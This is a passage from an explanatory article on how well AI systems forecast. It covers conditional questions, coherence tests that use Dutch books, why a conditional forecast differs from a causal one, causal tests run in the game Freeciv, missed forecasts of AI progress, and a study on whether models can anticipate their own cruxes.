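These tests probably overstate the danger for a forecasting bot. Most used unlabelled numbers, and the models outside the Freeciv test had little time to reason. When the models were told that a series showed COVID-19 cases and given the country and start date, the more capable ones did better again, though similar information didn't help with hyperinflation. FutureEval might not detect the fault if its bots had it. More than half of its questions are yes-or-no, and more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions in Freeciv, even at long range. Its numeric scores don't reward closeness to the correct answer, so putting probability on absurdly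 high values lowers the score no more than putting it on values that are slightly too high.

There is even less evidence about how well people forecast events in these simulated worlds. Lee and colleagues had ten members of the public answer 24 Freeciv questions. The group's combined forecast did about as well as giving every possible answer the same probability, but the participants were not expert forecasters.

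### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The second estimate could help a government decide which abilities to watch for.

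Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the condition often doesn't come true. If each condition has a 5% chance of coming true, a researcher needs about 2,000 questions to get 100 that can be scored.

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander reported this in November 2026 after talking to people at the institute, and wrote that the systems didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better answer within a few months.

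A researcher can also look for contradictions between a model's forecasts without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a share will rise by more than 5% but a 35% chance that it will rise by more than 3%. Someone trading at those odds could collect 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the share rises by more than 5%, and spend 35 cents on a bet that pays $1 if it rises by more than 3%. The second bet pays whenever the first does, so the trader makes at least 5 cents.

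A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against language models' forecasts of stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. This is a bad sign for conditional forecasting, which depends on such connections. For example, the chance of a rate cut multiplied by the chance that shares rise if there is one must equal the chance of both. Coherent forecasts can still be wrong, so passing this test would not show that a model's conditional forecasts were accurate.

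### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A good conditional forecast can mislead someone deciding on a policy, who wants to know what the policy would cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion in damage. Its estimate was 62% if the US passed a law pausing the training of advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if not. The first estimate was higher because it assumed that Congress would pass such a law only after a shock and that a world with a shock was more dangerous, not because it assumed a pause would cause damage.

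The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers for 10,000 possible futures. A shock occurs in 1,000 of them.

| | Futures | Futures with major damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Shock, no pause | 800 | 600 | 75% |
| No shock, pause | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| No shock, no pause | 8,900 | 267 | 3% |
| All futures with a pause | 300 | 122 | 41% |
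| All futures without a pause | 9,700 | 867 | 9% |

The conditional forecast is 41% with a pause and 9% without one, although a pause reduces the risk whether or not there is a shock. The forecast is higher with a pause because two-thirds of the futures with a pause include a shock, compared with about 8% of those without a pause.

Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(damage | pause) and the causal one as P(damage | do(pause)), where "do" means that someone imposes the pause regardless of what else is happening. To calculate the causal probability here, keep the chance of a shock at 10% in both cases:

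P(damage | do(pause)) = 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%

P(damage | do(no pause)) = 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 3% = 10.2%

So a pause would lower the risk by 2.4 percentage points. This calculation works only if nothing besides the shock affects both the law and the damage. A real forecaster would have to account for other common causes, such as the party in power. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask people about but feasible with AI. At least one company tries something similar, but he knew of no studies of how well it works.

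FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, instead tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide. It considers the resulting forecast causal only if a specific decider supplies the relevant background, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. A charity choosing whether to fund an application fits these conditions well, but Congress doesn't, and FutureSearch acknowledges it hasn't fixed the pause example. It judges the method by whether the reasoning looks right, which is much weaker evidence than a score.

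Researchers can use Freeciv to score causal forecasts. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and played on. In pilots with two such changes, all nine models' new forecasts were closer on average to what happened in the altered game than their original forecasts were. But the new forecasts could still be poor. In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360 when a civilisation became a republic, compared with 0.169 on the ordinary questions.

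Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven models in a modified version of Freeciv, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most did better than chance at predicting whether a change would raise or lower a quantity. They were much worse at predicting by how much. One of the study's scores compares the predicted and actual effects:

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects)

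If an edit gives a civilisation two extra cities and the model predicts five extra, the error is three and the score is 1 − 3/2, or −0.5. Predicting no effect scores zero, yet nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting. They overreacted, changing their forecasts as much for edits with little or no effect as for edits with a real effect. Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not reliably good at predicting the effects of edits.

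GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual on the game, so part of the difficulty was probably not knowing how the game works. The real world has no such manual, and people adapt to a policy in ways that Freeciv's rule-based players don't. Neither study tested top human forecasters on causal questions, so it is unclear whether they would do better.

### Forecasts of AI progress

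The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. Todd (2026) dated the first AI solution to September in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

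Some of the experts Alexander spoke to didn't see a problem, because even good forecasters sometimes miss. That is fair for the Millennium forecast alone, since about one in twenty events rated at 5% should happen. The result supports a 50% forecast ten times as strongly as a 5% one, but it is only one question.

The reply is less convincing when applied to the whole record. Todd compared his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI experts and the public with what happened over 18 months.

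| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% solved (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

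In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open maths problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

These misses are related, though. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Expecting it to slow down was a single mistake that would have made someone's forecasts too low on almost every line of the table. People have also overestimated progress, as when Metaculus expected the bots to gain on the Pros during the first four seasons. And Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. The record still suggests that forecasters tended to underestimate progress, but it contains far fewer separate errors than missed forecasts.

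The habit of favouring the status quo, which helps on most tournament questions, may have contributed. When a test score has been doubling every few months, forecasting little change is bold. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some people predicted AI's abilities well just by taking the trend lines seriously. The same people did worse on politics and culture, which Nardo expects to matter more for how AI develops from now on.

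### Reasons

Suppose an airline has a 30% chance of going bankrupt, and a supplier has to decide whether to keep giving it credit. The supplier also needs to know what the risk depends on, so that it can watch for warning signs or ask for payment in advance. De Neufville argues that a forecast of a single outcome is generally not enough for a decision, which also depends on why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. He thinks AI could help because it can answer follow-up questions cheaply and in detail.

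Asking an AI is one way to find out what matters to its forecast. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can name their cruxes in advance. The paper defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

The researchers collected about 30 forecasts on each of 15 Metaculus questions and nine on each of 59 college basketball games. A model then compared pairs of forecasts and listed the facts they disagreed on, called cruxes. The researchers pooled these with cruxes a model had predicted, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups contained both kinds. As a baseline, they shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random and counted again. Fewer groups contained both kinds before the shuffle than after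 it, whereas the two counts would have been similar if the predictions had matched the actual cruxes well.

On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, one predicted crux was whether the company would keep enough cash and borrowing capacity through April 2026. One actual crux was whether a bankruptcy-risk score calculated from its accounts put it in the danger zone. The predicted crux is broader and might still be useful to a supplier.

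The study's definition of a crux also leaves out some things a decision-maker would want to know. If all 30 forecasts agree that Frontier is short of cash, cash is not a crux, even though news of a large loan might change them all. The study therefore shows that models are bad at predicting where their own forecasts will disagree, which is only part of knowing what would change them. It also used mostly small, cheap models, and on the Metaculus questions the model that predicted the cruxes had not seen any search results. In the basketball test, it had seen every report the forecasts drew on and still did badly.

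Reber and colleagues also cite CruxBench, which measures how far the answer to a model's chosen question moves a prediction market. That is closer to what a decision-maker needs. The best model scored 0.016 bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a 50–50 question, and a baseline that picked the timing at random scored 0.007 bits.

For now, a user who wants to know what a bot's forecast depends on can run the bot several times and compare its reasoning. A single forecast shows some of the cruxes but misses many. On the Metaculus questions, comparing twelve forecasts revealed about five distinct cruxes, and more forecasts would probably have added few. In basketball, nine forecasts revealed 28 distinct cruxes, and the number was still rising.
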